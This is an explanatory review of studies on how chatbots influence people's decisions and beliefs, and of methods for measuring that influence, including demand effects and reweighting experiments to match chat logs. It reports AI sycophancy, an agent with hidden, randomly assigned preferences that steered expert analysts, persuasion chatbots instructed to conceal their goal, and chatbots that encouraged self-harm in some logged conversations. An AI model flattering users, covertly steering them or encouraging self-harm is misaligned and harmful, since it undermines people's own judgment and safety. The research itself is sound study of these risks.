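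A persuader shifts the average because it pushes everyone in the same direction, whereas an adviser responds to what each person wants. If an adviser reassures a generous person that giving £60 is admirable and someone short of money that keeping it is reasonable, it may influence both without changing the average.

The small sample can explain only part of the null result. The persuader in the petition experiment raised donations by 4.9% of the available bonus. On the same scale, the interval for the effect of AI advice in Maier and colleagues' study runs from a decrease of about 11 percentage points to an increase of 1 point, which excludes a rise as large as the one in the petition experiment. The comparison is rough because the charities were different and a possible £97 is much more than a small bonus.

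Before the conversation, participants who received advice stated how much they were inclined to give. That amount accounted for roughly 69% of the variation in their final donations, a figure calculated from the published test. Most people evidently gave close to the amount they first stated. But writing down an amount may itself make people reluctant to change it, and the group without advice never wrote one down. So the study can't show whether the adviser strengthened people's initial inclinations, weakened them or had no effect on them.

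*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment on how chatbots affect decisions with real financial consequences. The researchers gave 1,500 people ten decisions each, from a set of 30 that economists commonly study, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants first indicated which way they were leaning. For each decision, the researchers then randomly assigned them to no conversation, an ordinary AI chatbot or a more sycophantic one.

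Their measure of polarisation is the gap between the average choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. Suppose half the participants are inclined to give £10 and the other half £50. If advice moves them to £15 and £45, the gap falls from £40 to £30, but the overall average stays at £30, so an analysis of the overall average alone would show no effect.

The ordinary chatbot brought people's choices closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, even though it offered 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that the new information in the advice outweighed the flattery. Of 249 expert researchers, 82% had predicted that AI advice would move people's choices further apart. The effect was weaker with the more sycophantic chatbot, but that chatbot did not significantly polarise choices compared with no conversation.

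The result does not contradict Cheng and colleagues, who compared an affirming chatbot with a critical one and had no group without advice. In both experiments, more sycophancy pulled people towards their starting position. The decisions were also very different. Someone who learned the rules of a sharing game two minutes ago has only a weak preference and no pride at stake, so Conlon and Schwardmann's finding may not hold for a quarrel with a sister.

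An assistant becomes a persuader when it is given a goal. *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI assistants advised players on how many tokens to contribute to a group effort. Some assistants were instructed to favour cooperation and others to favour the player's own interest. The selfish assistants typically recommended contributing two or three tokens less, the cooperative ones about one token more, and the selfish ones had the strongest effect. Only the selfish assistants changed the contributions of players who were already cooperative, while the personalised cooperative assistants raised those of individualistic players. In each case, the assistant moved people whose inclinations ran against its goal. So finding that a neutral adviser has no effect is weak evidence that a chatbot with a sales target would have none.

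### Analysts whose agent had a hidden preference

An AI agent carries out tasks in many steps, for instance by writing and running code. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts who hand work to an agent still make the important decisions themselves. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, tested this assumption with 50 professionals who estimate causes and effects from data. Each spent about an hour working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to analyse whether an advisory programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative.

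The analysis required five decisions, and each had two defensible options. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| Method of comparison | Adjusted levels | Changes over time (difference-in-differences) |
| Farms to include | All members | Only farms that enrolled |
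| Weight of each farm | By its production | Equal |
| Recommendation | Discontinue the programme | Roll it out |

A virtual coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each participant and each decision. The participants did not know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), hidden instructions gave the agent its preferences and also required it to stay honest, not alter the data and drop its preference if the evidence was clearly against it.

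On the first four decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time. As with the 75.6% in Luettgau and colleagues' study, part of this figure has nothing to do with influence, because some analysts would have chosen that option anyway. If people chose a given option 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and 14% of the time when the agent favoured the alternative, the effect of the agent's preference is:

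$$86\%-14\%=72\text{ percentage points}$$

This matches the published estimate. If nobody deliberately does the opposite of what the agent suggests, about 14% of choices would go to the first option and 14% to the second regardless of the coin flip, while the other 72% would go to whichever option the coin flip selected. The agent's preference also made participants 53 percentage points more likely to abandon a side they had already taken.

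The agent had much less direct effect on the final recommendation. Participants were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend rolling out the programme when the agent favoured it, but with only 50 people the difference was not statistically significant. The agent seems to have influenced the outcome earlier, through the choice of measure and method, which largely determined the results that participants then weighed up. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's random preferences on the four technical decisions predicted 82% of the recommendations correctly, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

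When the researchers later asked participants to justify their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's.

The experts may have followed the agent without noticing, as KIberblick reported in its German headline, but their answers don't prove it. Someone justifying the choice to measure yield per hectare is expected to give reasons, and most analysts would find it odd to add where they first heard them. The experts may have heard a good argument, agreed with it and adopted it, which is how advice normally works. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the participants were persuaded or merely went along. Both of the options the participants chose between were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake.

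The analysts had little reason to resist in this setting. The cooperative was fictional, they had an hour, and nobody would lose money or a reputation over the wrong weighting. On a project of their own, they might already have a preferred method and colleagues who would question a departure from it. According to KIberblick, the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, so it is slightly weaker than a true preregistration. This matters little for an effect as large as 72 points, but the smaller effects should be treated with more caution.

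In ordinary use, an agent's preferences are not randomly assigned. A model that tends to favour one statistical method will favour it for every analyst who asks, so many independent studies could end up using the same method without anyone intending it. An experiment with randomly assigned preferences can measure how strongly people follow an agent, but finding out which choices it usually leads them to make requires separate tests of the unmodified model.

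The study also reveals a problem with asking people how much AI has influenced them. In Luettgau and colleagues' follow-up, many participants reported following a chatbot's advice even though they had only chatted about their hobbies, which suggests that such questions can exaggerate influence. The analysts' explanations understated it, rarely mentioning an agent whose random preferences had settled most of their technical choices. A survey that asks whether people followed an AI's advice could therefore overstate or understate its influence, and the answers alone wouldn't show which.

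## Records of real chatbot use as a benchmark for experiments

Companies that run chatbots keep logs of users' conversations. Unlike surveys about advice, these logs don't depend on what people remember or are willing to admit. Researchers can use them to find out which problems people bring to a chatbot, how long they talk and how often the chatbot affirms them.

Chatbot logs have no comparison group, and they end where the chat ends. If a woman describes a quarrel with her sister and then closes the app, the log doesn't show whether she apologised, or whether she would have apologised without the chatbot. Researchers still need experiments to measure how chatbots influence people. Logs help mainly by showing how closely an experiment resembles ordinary use.

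### What people ask Claude

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) draws on a random sample of 1 million conversations from March and April 2026. The researchers filtered the sample so that each user counted once, which left about 639,000 conversations. They then used a language model to identify conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, such as whether to take a job. About 38,000 conversations, or 6%, qualified.

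To protect privacy, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 sort and grade the conversations. They checked a few of its judgments by hand, using conversations users had permitted them to read. The grading criteria were whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged, kept its praise in proportion and spoke frankly.

Health and wellness made up 27% of the guidance conversations, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of all guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. So roughly a third of the sycophantic conversations were about relationships.

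This makes quarrels a sensible choice for an experiment on sycophancy, but they don't represent the range of advice people seek, because relationship advice of any kind came up in only about 0.7% of the 639,000 conversations.

The 25% is much lower than the 51% that Cheng and colleagues found on Reddit posts. But forum members had judged all of those posters to be in the wrong, and Claude's users are presumably sometimes in the right. The grader also had only the user's side of the story, so it could assess how Claude behaved but not who was to blame.

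How much an experimental effect matters in practice depends partly on how often chatbots are sycophantic. In Cheng and colleagues' live study, an affirming chatbot raised people's ratings of how right they had been by about one point compared with a critical one. Suppose a company cut the share of relationship conversations that are sycophantic from 25% to 12.5%. Even if the full experimental effect applied to every changed conversation, the average rating across all relationship conversations would fall by only about 0.13 points. The real change would probably be smaller, because the company would replace flattery with balanced advice rather than criticism.

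Logs also link sycophancy to pushback from users. Users pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with 15% on average in other domains. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. Anthropic suggests that pressure from users makes it harder for Claude to stay neutral. If so, sycophantic replies go disproportionately to people who pressed for them. Cheng and colleagues' experiment does not capture this, because they told each chatbot which side to take regardless of what the participant wrote.

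### Conversations too rare or too harmful to stage

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million Claude conversations for patterns that could weaken people's control over their own beliefs and choices. In some, Claude confirmed a user's belief that they were being persecuted. In others, it wrote an entire personal message that the user appeared to send unchanged. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, though the rate was substantially higher in personal domains such as relationships. An experiment with 800 conversations that resembled the overall mix would contain, on average, less than one severe case.

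Users gave higher ratings to interactions with more of this potential for harm, so ratings are a poor substitute for evidence about what happened to users afterwards.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the chat logs of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that using chatbots had harmed them psychologically. All the logs contained signs of delusional thinking, such as believing that the chatbot was conscious or that the user had worked out how to travel faster than light. One of the 19 died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Researchers could not ethically set out to produce such cases, so they have to learn from people who have already been harmed.

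The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. A language model labelled each message using 28 categories that the researchers had developed by reading the logs. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%.

The median conversation was 14 messages long, slightly shorter than the eight rounds in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, so eight rounds is a realistic length for a single chat even for these users. But a few very long conversations raised the average to about 82 messages, and each person had about 250 conversations on average. A single eight-round chat doesn't reproduce this repeated use or the occasional very long conversation.

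Moore and colleagues labelled more than 70% of the chatbot's messages as sycophantic. They counted messages instead of conversations, and their definition included summarising what the user had just said, so the figure isn't directly comparable to Anthropic's 9%. They also excluded logs without signs of delusion and had no logs from unharmed users for comparison. The study therefore can't show that flattery was more common in these conversations than in ordinary ones, or that it caused the delusions.

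A similar problem affects their finding that conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest. Affection from the chatbot may keep people talking, or people who are already attached may both talk longer and express their attachment. De Freitas and colleagues could separate these explanations in their study of goodbyes because they randomly assigned the chatbot's replies.

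Moore and colleagues' checks show that automated graders can mislabel messages. Two researchers read every message that the model had labelled as expressing violent thoughts, and agreed with the label for only 82 of 133. Such errors matter most when the behaviour is rare. If one conversation in a thousand is harmful and a grader wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand, the count doubles. Companies that protect privacy by keeping people from reading conversations have fewer chances to catch these mistakes.

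### Platform data and a trial from OpenAI and MIT

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) combined an analysis of chat logs with an experiment. For the log analysis, researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran automated classifiers on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations. They first used broad classifiers to detect signs such as loneliness or dependence. When a broad classifier detected one, they used narrower classifiers to check for details, such as whether the user was seeking support or the chatbot was using pet names. They stored only the classifiers' labels.

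The study compared heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode with a random sample of other voice users. More than 4,000 people from the two groups also answered a survey.

The other half was a preregistered randomized trial. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports it in full. The researchers enrolled 2,539 people and analysed the 981 who met the completion requirements. Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days and received $100.

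The researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. They also randomly assigned participants to daily personal prompts (such as reflecting on a treasured memory), non-personal prompts (such as learning to budget) or no set topic, making nine groups. The main outcomes were loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use.

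| | Platform data | Trial |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional conversations | Concentrated among a small number of users | More frequent among the heaviest users |
| Heavy use | Went with slightly more distress when ChatGPT changed | Went with more dependence and less contact with people |
| Voice compared with text | Most emotional cues 3 to 10 times as common | No clear increase |

The two halves' agreement about heavy use is weaker evidence than it seems, because the trial didn't randomly assign participants to talk for longer, so both halves found only a correlation. Someone whose friends have moved away may see fewer people and talk to ChatGPT more, without either causing the other. In the trial, people who had less contact with others at the start did use the chatbot slightly more (a correlation of −0.09). Longer use was also associated with a fall in contact by the end (−0.22, or about 5%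 of the variation).

The trial also had few very heavy users. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, and the heaviest user averaged about 28 minutes.

The disagreement about voice is more informative. When the researchers randomly assigned people to voice or text, they did not find the link seen in the logs between talking aloud and being more emotional with a chatbot, and text conversations contained the most emotional cues overall. Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice. That is plausible, though nearly 70% of participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode and may have felt awkward speaking to it. Fang and colleagues add that typing is more discreet around other people.

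Fang and colleagues also found that voice users ended the trial slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than text users, after adjusting for how long they had used it. This result is hard to interpret because voice itself increased use, from an average of 4.4 minutes a day by text to 6.2 with the engaging voice. Someone who typed for six minutes a day was therefore unusually keen, whereas that much use was typical with the engaging voice. Comparing people at equal minutes brings back differences between the groups that random assignment had removed.

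On average, participants became slightly less lonely and spent less time with other people. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the researchers can't tell whether ChatGPT or the time of year caused these changes.

### Chosen and assigned conversations

The 28-day study in the 2026 paper by Shi and colleagues is the same trial, with the same 981 participants and preregistration, so it adds an outcome but does not replicate the earlier findings. At the start and end, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and could pick more than one option.

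| Assigned topic | Chose AI at the start | Chose AI at the end | Conversations classed as emotional support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 43.1% |
| No set topic | 24.9% | 34.4% | 9.6% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | Almost none |

Shi and colleagues conclude that daily use shifts preferences towards AI only when conversations turn personal. The middle row complicates this, because people with no set topic had less than a quarter as many emotional conversations as people with personal prompts, yet their preference shifted nearly as much. Perhaps people are more affected by conversations they start about their own worries than by those started by a prompt. Or perhaps freedom to use the chatbot for anything makes people like it more. The trial can't distinguish these explanations, but both suggest that assigning a topic can change the result.

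The first column also shows that the personal and non-personal groups started 11 points apart, although random assignment should have made them similar. With about 327 people in each group, chance would rarely produce such a gap (the interval for the gap runs from about 5 to 18 points). One possible reason is that more than 60% of the people enrolled are missing from the analysis. Those who disliked discussing personal matters with an AI may have been more likely to drop out if they got personal prompts. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's initial preference, which helps, but the groups may differ in other ways.

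Their two shorter experiments give clearer evidence about choice. In both, AI support beat human support only among people who had wanted an AI. An automated grader rated the AI's replies to these people as no more empathetic than its replies to people who had wanted a human, so the same kind of conversation apparently did more for people who had wanted an AI.

This didn't carry over to every outcome. Of the participants who had talked to an AI, 70% said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a human. The effect was about equally strong whichever partner people had originally wanted. An experiment that ignores choice could therefore estimate the average effect on future preferences fairly well.

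Researchers can let participants make some choices and still use random assignment. In their three-week study, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned the chatbot but let people pick from 16 topics.

### Reweighting an experiment to match real use

Let $s$ be a type of situation, such as a quarrel or a career decision, and $\tau(s)$ the average effect of the chatbot in that type. If a share $q(s)$ of the experiment's participants discuss type $s$, the experiment estimates:

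$$\sum_s q(s)\,\tau(s)$$

If type $s$ makes up a share $p(s)$ of real use, the average effect in real use is:

$$\sum_s p(s)\,\tau(s)$$

The effects come from experiments and $p(s)$ from logs. The numbers in the following example are invented. The effect is how many points an affirming chatbot adds to people's certainty that they are right, compared with a neutral chatbot.

| Type of problem | Effect | Share of experiment | Share of real use |
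|---|---|---|---|
| Quarrel | 1.0 | 70% | 20% |
| Career decision | 0.4 | 20% | 40% |
| Health worry | 0.1 | 10% | 40% |

The experiment's average is 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.79 points. With the shares from real use, the average is 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.40 points. The experiment's average is about twice as large as the one in real use, even though the experiment measured every effect correctly.

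Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. Suppose the experiment had 1,000 participants, split evenly between the two chatbots within each type, and ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5. The 95% interval would be 0.60 to 0.98 for the original average and 0.11 to 0.69 for the reweighted one. The second interval is wider because only 100 people discussed a health worry, and they now count for 40% of the result. Researchers can avoid this by consulting logs before recruiting and sampling situations in the proportions found there, as in Brunswik's representative design.

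Researchers also have to decide whether to measure real use as a share of users or of conversations. Anthropic counted each user once. If researchers count every conversation instead, someone who asks about her marriage every night gets far more weight than someone who asks about his salary once a year. The choice depends on whether they are studying the typical user or the typical conversation.

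### Where reweighting fails

If an experiment leaves out a type of problem, the effect for that type is unknown, and reweighting the other types cannot reveal it. Suppose the three invented types cover only 90% of real use, and the other 10% consists of crises that an ethics board would not allow in an experiment. The three types contribute 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.36 points to the overall average. If the effect in a crisis could be anywhere from −1 to +3 points, the overall average could be anywhere from 0.26 to 0.66.

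Even a perfectly measured average would be of little use for very rare harms. If a delusional spiral occurred in one conversation in a thousand and moved a 7-point rating by the full six points, it would shift the average by 0.006 points. Researchers need to count and study such cases separately.

An experiment can also include a type of conversation but miss important cases within it. A log's "relationships" category would include both divorces and the mild conflicts that Cheng and colleagues studied, but giving the mild conflicts more weight does not show what happens in a divorce.

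The hardest problem is that experiments include people who would never have asked a chatbot about the matter. Suppose that only a quarter of the participants with a health worry would have asked one, and that the effect is 0.7 points for them and −0.1 for the rest. The average is then 0.25 × 0.7 − 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.1, the figure in the table. But the logs contain only people who chose to ask, so the figure for health should be 0.7. This change raises the average effect in real use from 0.40 to 0.64, even if the effects for quarrels and careers are the same whether or not people would have chosen to ask.

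Researchers can ask participants, before assigning them to a chatbot, whether they would have taken the problem to one, and then estimate the effect separately for those who say yes. These answers are only participants' predictions of their own behavior. In Shi and colleagues' shorter experiments, between 63% and 70% of people preferred an AI when the alternative was a stranger. But at the start of the 28-day trial, where the human could be a friend, only 25% chose AI for personal issues.

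## Demand effects: when participants respond to the study itself

Reweighting an experiment to match real use only helps if the experiment measured its effects correctly. It may not have, because participants know they are in a study. If they guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, a chatbot that influenced nobody can appear to have changed people's minds. Psychologists call this a demand effect.

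The psychiatrist Martin Orne made the idea of demand effects famous, partly through informal demonstrations. *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) describes how casual acquaintances responded when they had agreed to either do a favour or take part in a brief experiment, and were then told to do five push-ups. Those doing a favour typically asked "Why?", while those taking part in an experiment asked "Where?" In another trial, the experimenter gave people about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions, took away their watches and told them to keep working. They kept working until the experimenter gave up after five and a half hours. Others were told to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces, and they also tended to continue for hours.

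These groups had only three or four people each. Orne's explanation was that participants want the study to succeed and to be a "good subject". They look for clues to its purpose in everything from campus rumours to the procedure itself, and he called these clues demand characteristics. If researchers give the same test before and after a treatment, he wrote, "even the dullest college student is aware that some change is expected."

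### Guessing, wanting and adjusting

A demand effect occurs only if participants guess the hypothesis, want to help or thwart the researchers, and manage to adjust their answers accordingly. The three main designs for studying chatbots are vulnerable to demand effects in different ways.

Participants can most easily guess what a study is testing when researchers assign them a conversation about politics. They rate a statement, a chatbot argues for it, and they rate it again, which is the procedure Orne warned about. In the experiments of Cheng and colleagues, people saw one reply or one chatbot, rated themselves only afterwards, and had no way of knowing that others got the opposite verdict. They could still suspect that the researchers wanted to know whether the verdict had swayed them. Researchers who ask the same question twice often cite a 2021 paper that found little distortion from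 doing so. But *Repeated Measure Designs in Survey Experiments* points out that the 2021 paper's conclusion rests on just six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly professional survey-takers.

The wish to help the researcher competes with the fewest other motives in vignette studies, because participants have nothing else at stake in their answers. Someone rating her own part in a quarrel also cares about being honest with herself or looking good. Resistance seems most likely in persuasion experiments, because people may dislike noticing that a chatbot is trying to persuade them. Orne suspected that subtle clues to a study's purpose have the most influence, and that people who see the purpose too plainly "lean over backwards to be honest".

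Participants can also adjust their answers most easily when they are responding to a vignette. Someone with no settled view of a stranger's quarrel can tick a 5 instead of a 4 without feeling dishonest, whereas someone answering about her own quarrel has to override an opinion she already holds. These points are inferred from how the designs work, and the evidence on the size of demand effects comes mostly from other kinds of study.

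### Telling participants the hypothesis

If participants want to help, telling them the hypothesis should make the expected result stronger. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested this with more than 12,000 people by repeating five well-known designs from political science. One examined whether people prefer a news story from an outlet friendly to their party. Another examined whether they are less willing to attack a country when they read that it is a democracy. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to learn the purpose beforehand, then calculated how much this changed each experiment's result:

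$$\left(\bar Y_{\text{told, treated}}-\bar Y_{\text{told, control}}\right)-\left(\bar Y_{\text{not told, treated}}-\bar Y_{\text{not told, control}}\right)$$

A demand effect would push the groups' average answers ($\bar Y$) in the direction the hypothesis predicts, but the researchers found no sign of one. In one survey, they told some people to expect a preference for friendly news and others to expect the reverse, and neither message had a detectable effect.

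They then offered 25 cents for answers that supported the hypothesis. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, the payment increased the effect by 14 percentage points in the democracy experiment and by 5 points, a borderline result, in one on welfare. It made no detectable difference in samples from a commercial survey company or across all the experiments combined.

Some people might have guessed the purpose without any help. Mummolo and Peterson therefore compared participants who had correctly guessed the hypothesis of one experiment with everyone else in the next. The treatment effect was 6 points larger among those who had guessed correctly, but the difference was not significant. Even if demand caused all of that difference, it would have inflated the average effect by only two or three points, because most people guessed wrong. That hardly matters for a chatbot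 that shifts opinions by 10 points on a 100-point scale, but it could matter a great deal for the small differences in studies that last several weeks.

The researchers themselves suggest that the null result may reflect inattention, since many participants picked the wrong hypothesis from a list minutes after reading the right one. *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, relays the same objection. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* found that hints do have some effect. It combined 252 results from 52 studies that had deliberately given participants hints about the hypothesis. On average, the hints moved answers towards the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations (0.12 to 0.31), though the effect varied a lot between studies.

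Inattention offers much less protection against demand effects when people discuss their own conflicts, because nobody can type eight rounds of messages about a falling-out with a friend as inattentively as they can fill in a questionnaire. Mummolo and Peterson also argued that online surveys are relatively safe because no researcher is present to give off cues. A chatbot partly removes that safeguard, since it responds to participants personally and they may take it for the study's representative. If it keeps assuring them that they were right, they may think they are supposed to agree.

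The experiment on warning labels by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues comes closest to testing demand effects directly. Its strongest warning about sycophancy nearly gave away the hypothesis, yet barely changed people's ratings of how right they had been. But participants eager to confirm that flattery works would have rated themselves higher, while those who heeded the warning would have rated themselves lower. If the study included both, their responses could have cancelled out.

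### Putting bounds on the effect

Researchers can also measure how much demand could affect their own results. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) proposes creating demand on purpose. Researchers run the same experiment with extra groups, telling some that they expect higher answers than normal and others that they expect lower ones. If these nudges are stronger than the study's existing hints, the answer people would give without any wish to please lies between the two sets of answers.

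Demand doesn't necessarily distort a comparison between two chatbots. Let $\tau$ be the true effect, and let $\delta_1$ and $\delta_0$ be the amounts by which demand shifts average answers in the treatment and comparison groups:

$$\text{observed effect}=\tau+(\delta_1-\delta_0)$$

If everyone exaggerates by the same amount, the two terms cancel. The problem is exaggeration that differs between the groups. Write $a^+$ for the average answer after an upward nudge and $a^-$ for the average after a downward one, with 1 for treatment and 0 for comparison. The bounds on the true effect are then:

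$$a^-_1-a^+_0\;\le\;\tau\;\le\;a^+_1-a^-_0$$

The lower bound assumes the worst case for the researchers' claim, and the upper bound assumes the best case. In a hypothetical experiment, participants discuss a conflict with an affirming or a neutral chatbot, then rate how right they were on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Chatbot | Nudged down | No nudge | Nudged up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirming | 5.0 | 5.1 | 5.2 |
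| Neutral | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.6 |

The ordinary estimate is 5.1 − 4.5 = 0.6 points. The lower bound is 5.0 − 4.6 = 0.4 and the upper bound 5.2 − 4.3 = 0.9, so demand of this strength can't account for the whole effect. With 200 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1.5, allowing for sampling error with a 95% margin around both bounds widens the range to about 0.1 to 1.2. The study needs 1,200 people instead of 400.

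de Quidt and colleagues tried the method on eleven standard tasks from economics, with about 19,000 participants. Their weak nudge read, for example, "We expect that participants who are shown these instructions will invest more" than they normally would. On average, answers after the upward and downward versions differed by only 0.13 standard deviations. The strong nudge told people "You will do us a favor" by giving or working more (or less), and it opened a gap of 0.6 standard deviations. So people can respond to researchers' wishes when the request is plain enough, and the small effects of ordinary hints are not simply due to an inability to comply.

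In one of the tasks, people pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes, with or without pay for their score. The weak nudges gave a range of 0.67 to 0.75 standard deviations for the effect of pay. The strong nudges gave a wider range, 0.23 to 1.21, which still excludes zero.

The bounds fail if many participants do the opposite of what the researchers ask. In a separate experiment, people played a money game twice, the second time with a strong nudge. About 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% didn't change and only 5% moved the other way. The bounds also fail if the nudge changes the task itself, a particular danger with chatbots. A participant who reads before the chat that she should end up feeling more in the right will tell her story differently, and the chatbot will reply differently. Giving the nudge between the chat and the ratings avoids this, but misses any effect of demand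 on the conversation itself.

### When people learn the chatbot's goal

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports an experiment from the summer of 2026 that comes close to testing for demand effects in live persuasion, although its purpose was to evaluate a law. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to ensure that people know when they are interacting with an AI. The experiment tested whether a notice telling people this makes a chatbot less persuasive.

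The researchers recruited 1,500 British adults through Prolific and reused the procedure from Hackenburg and colleagues' political experiments. They chose 60 policy statements on which chatbots had been fairly persuasive. The chats lasted two to six rounds, and the researchers again instructed the chatbot to persuade with facts and not to reveal its goal. The survey described the chat as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy.

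The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three groups. The control group saw an ordinary chat window. The second group had to spend at least ten seconds on a card explaining that their partner was an AI chatbot, and a banner repeated this during the chat. The third group saw the same card with the added line "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." Their card also named the position the chatbot would defend, quoted its instructions and disclosed that the chatbot was not supposed to admit to persuading.

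| What participants saw | Average rise in support (points) |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 |
| Notice that the partner was an AI | 13.1 |
| The same notice, plus the chatbot's goal and instructions | 6.3 |

The AI notice made practically no difference. After adjusting for people's initial opinions, the researchers estimated its effect at 0.06 points (90% interval −1.97 to 2.08), well within the ±3.7 points they had preregistered as negligible. Although 97.8% of people later recalled the notice correctly, they learned little from it, since 98% of the control group also realised they were talking to an AI.

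Revealing the goal cut the shift by 6.8 points compared with the AI notice alone (95% interval 4.4 to 9.3). People who knew the goal reported looking for flaws in the arguments more often, and 15.5% of them openly disagreed in the chat, compared with about 7% in each of the other groups. They didn't become noticeably angrier or leave sooner, and if anything they wrote slightly more messages. The card combined the goal, the method and the order to conceal, so the experiment can't show which part mattered. Only 79% recalled the disclosure afterwards, so its effect on people who took it in may be somewhat larger.

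Participants who read an explicit statement that the chatbot was meant to win their support changed their ratings half as much as those who did not. If participants were moving their ratings towards whatever aim they could identify, this group should have moved most. The result counts against the suspicion that persuasion experiments mainly record polite agreement with the chatbot.

However, the chatbot's goal differs from the researchers' hypothesis. Someone who reads a prominent warning and then sees the same rating scale again may well conclude that the study is about whether warnings work. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had preregistered the prediction that disclosure would reduce persuasion. A participant who guessed this and wanted to confirm it would report a smaller change, so the drop could be partly a demand effect.

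In rough terms, the weak nudges tested by de Quidt and colleagues would correspond to a gap of about 3.5 points on this opinion scale, and their strong ones to about 16. Ordinary hints would therefore explain perhaps half of the 6.8-point drop, and only something like an explicit request would explain all of it. The open disagreement in the chats also suggests at least some of the resistance was real. To settle the question, researchers could tell some people in each group after the chat that they expect the card to reduce opinion change, and tell others that they expect the card to increase it.

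The table also lacks a group that nobody tried to persuade. The 12.6 points are the difference between two ratings by the same people, so they may include some change that comes from answering twice. Hackenburg and colleagues had a control group, so they could subtract any such change.

### Practical defences

Bounding demand effects is expensive, and most researchers rely on careful design instead. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson conclude in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* that good design is normally enough. But each of the usual design methods has gaps when the treatment is a conversation.

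A cover story hides a study's purpose from participants. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, studied whether people write differently with an AI when they expect detection software to scan the result. He advertised the study as research on how people use AI writing tools, which was true but vague. A vague description is easier to defend than a lie, though any concealment conflicts to some degree with telling participants everything before they consent. Lying can also make participants distrust researchers. One of Orne's participants told him that "Psychologists always lie!", and people who think so will second-guess honest instructions too, including the nudges that the bounding method depends on.

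At the end of the study, Tabach asked his 21 writers what they thought it was about, and none of them guessed correctly. Such probes for suspicion take little effort, but it is easy to trust them too much. Orne described a "pact of ignorance", in which participants sense that admitting they saw through the study might spoil their data, and the experimenter would rather not find out. Dropping everyone who guessed correctly can make the treatment groups less comparable, because the treatment may affect who guesses. For example, participants are more likely to guess the purpose if the chatbot flatters them outrageously than if it is neutral. Mummolo and Peterson avoided this problem by using people's guesses about an earlier experiment.

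Blinding keeps people from knowing which condition a participant is in. Participants can tell whether a chatbot agrees with them, but they can be kept unaware that other versions exist. Group assignments can also be withheld from the software. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's server never received them, so the chatbot could not adapt to what participants had read. In a Wizard of Oz experiment, the person secretly operating the chatbot should be blind to condition too.

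Using a neutral chatbot as the comparator cancels out demand that the groups share. Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, gave 336 people a chatbot that favoured higher defence spending, lower spending or neither. They avoided drawing attention to the slant, but afterwards asked everyone to "reassess" their opinion, which strongly hints that it should have changed. All three groups got this hint, so it can't by itself explain why their answers moved apart. But only the slanted chatbots suggested which way to change, and a neutral comparator can't remove that kind of demand.

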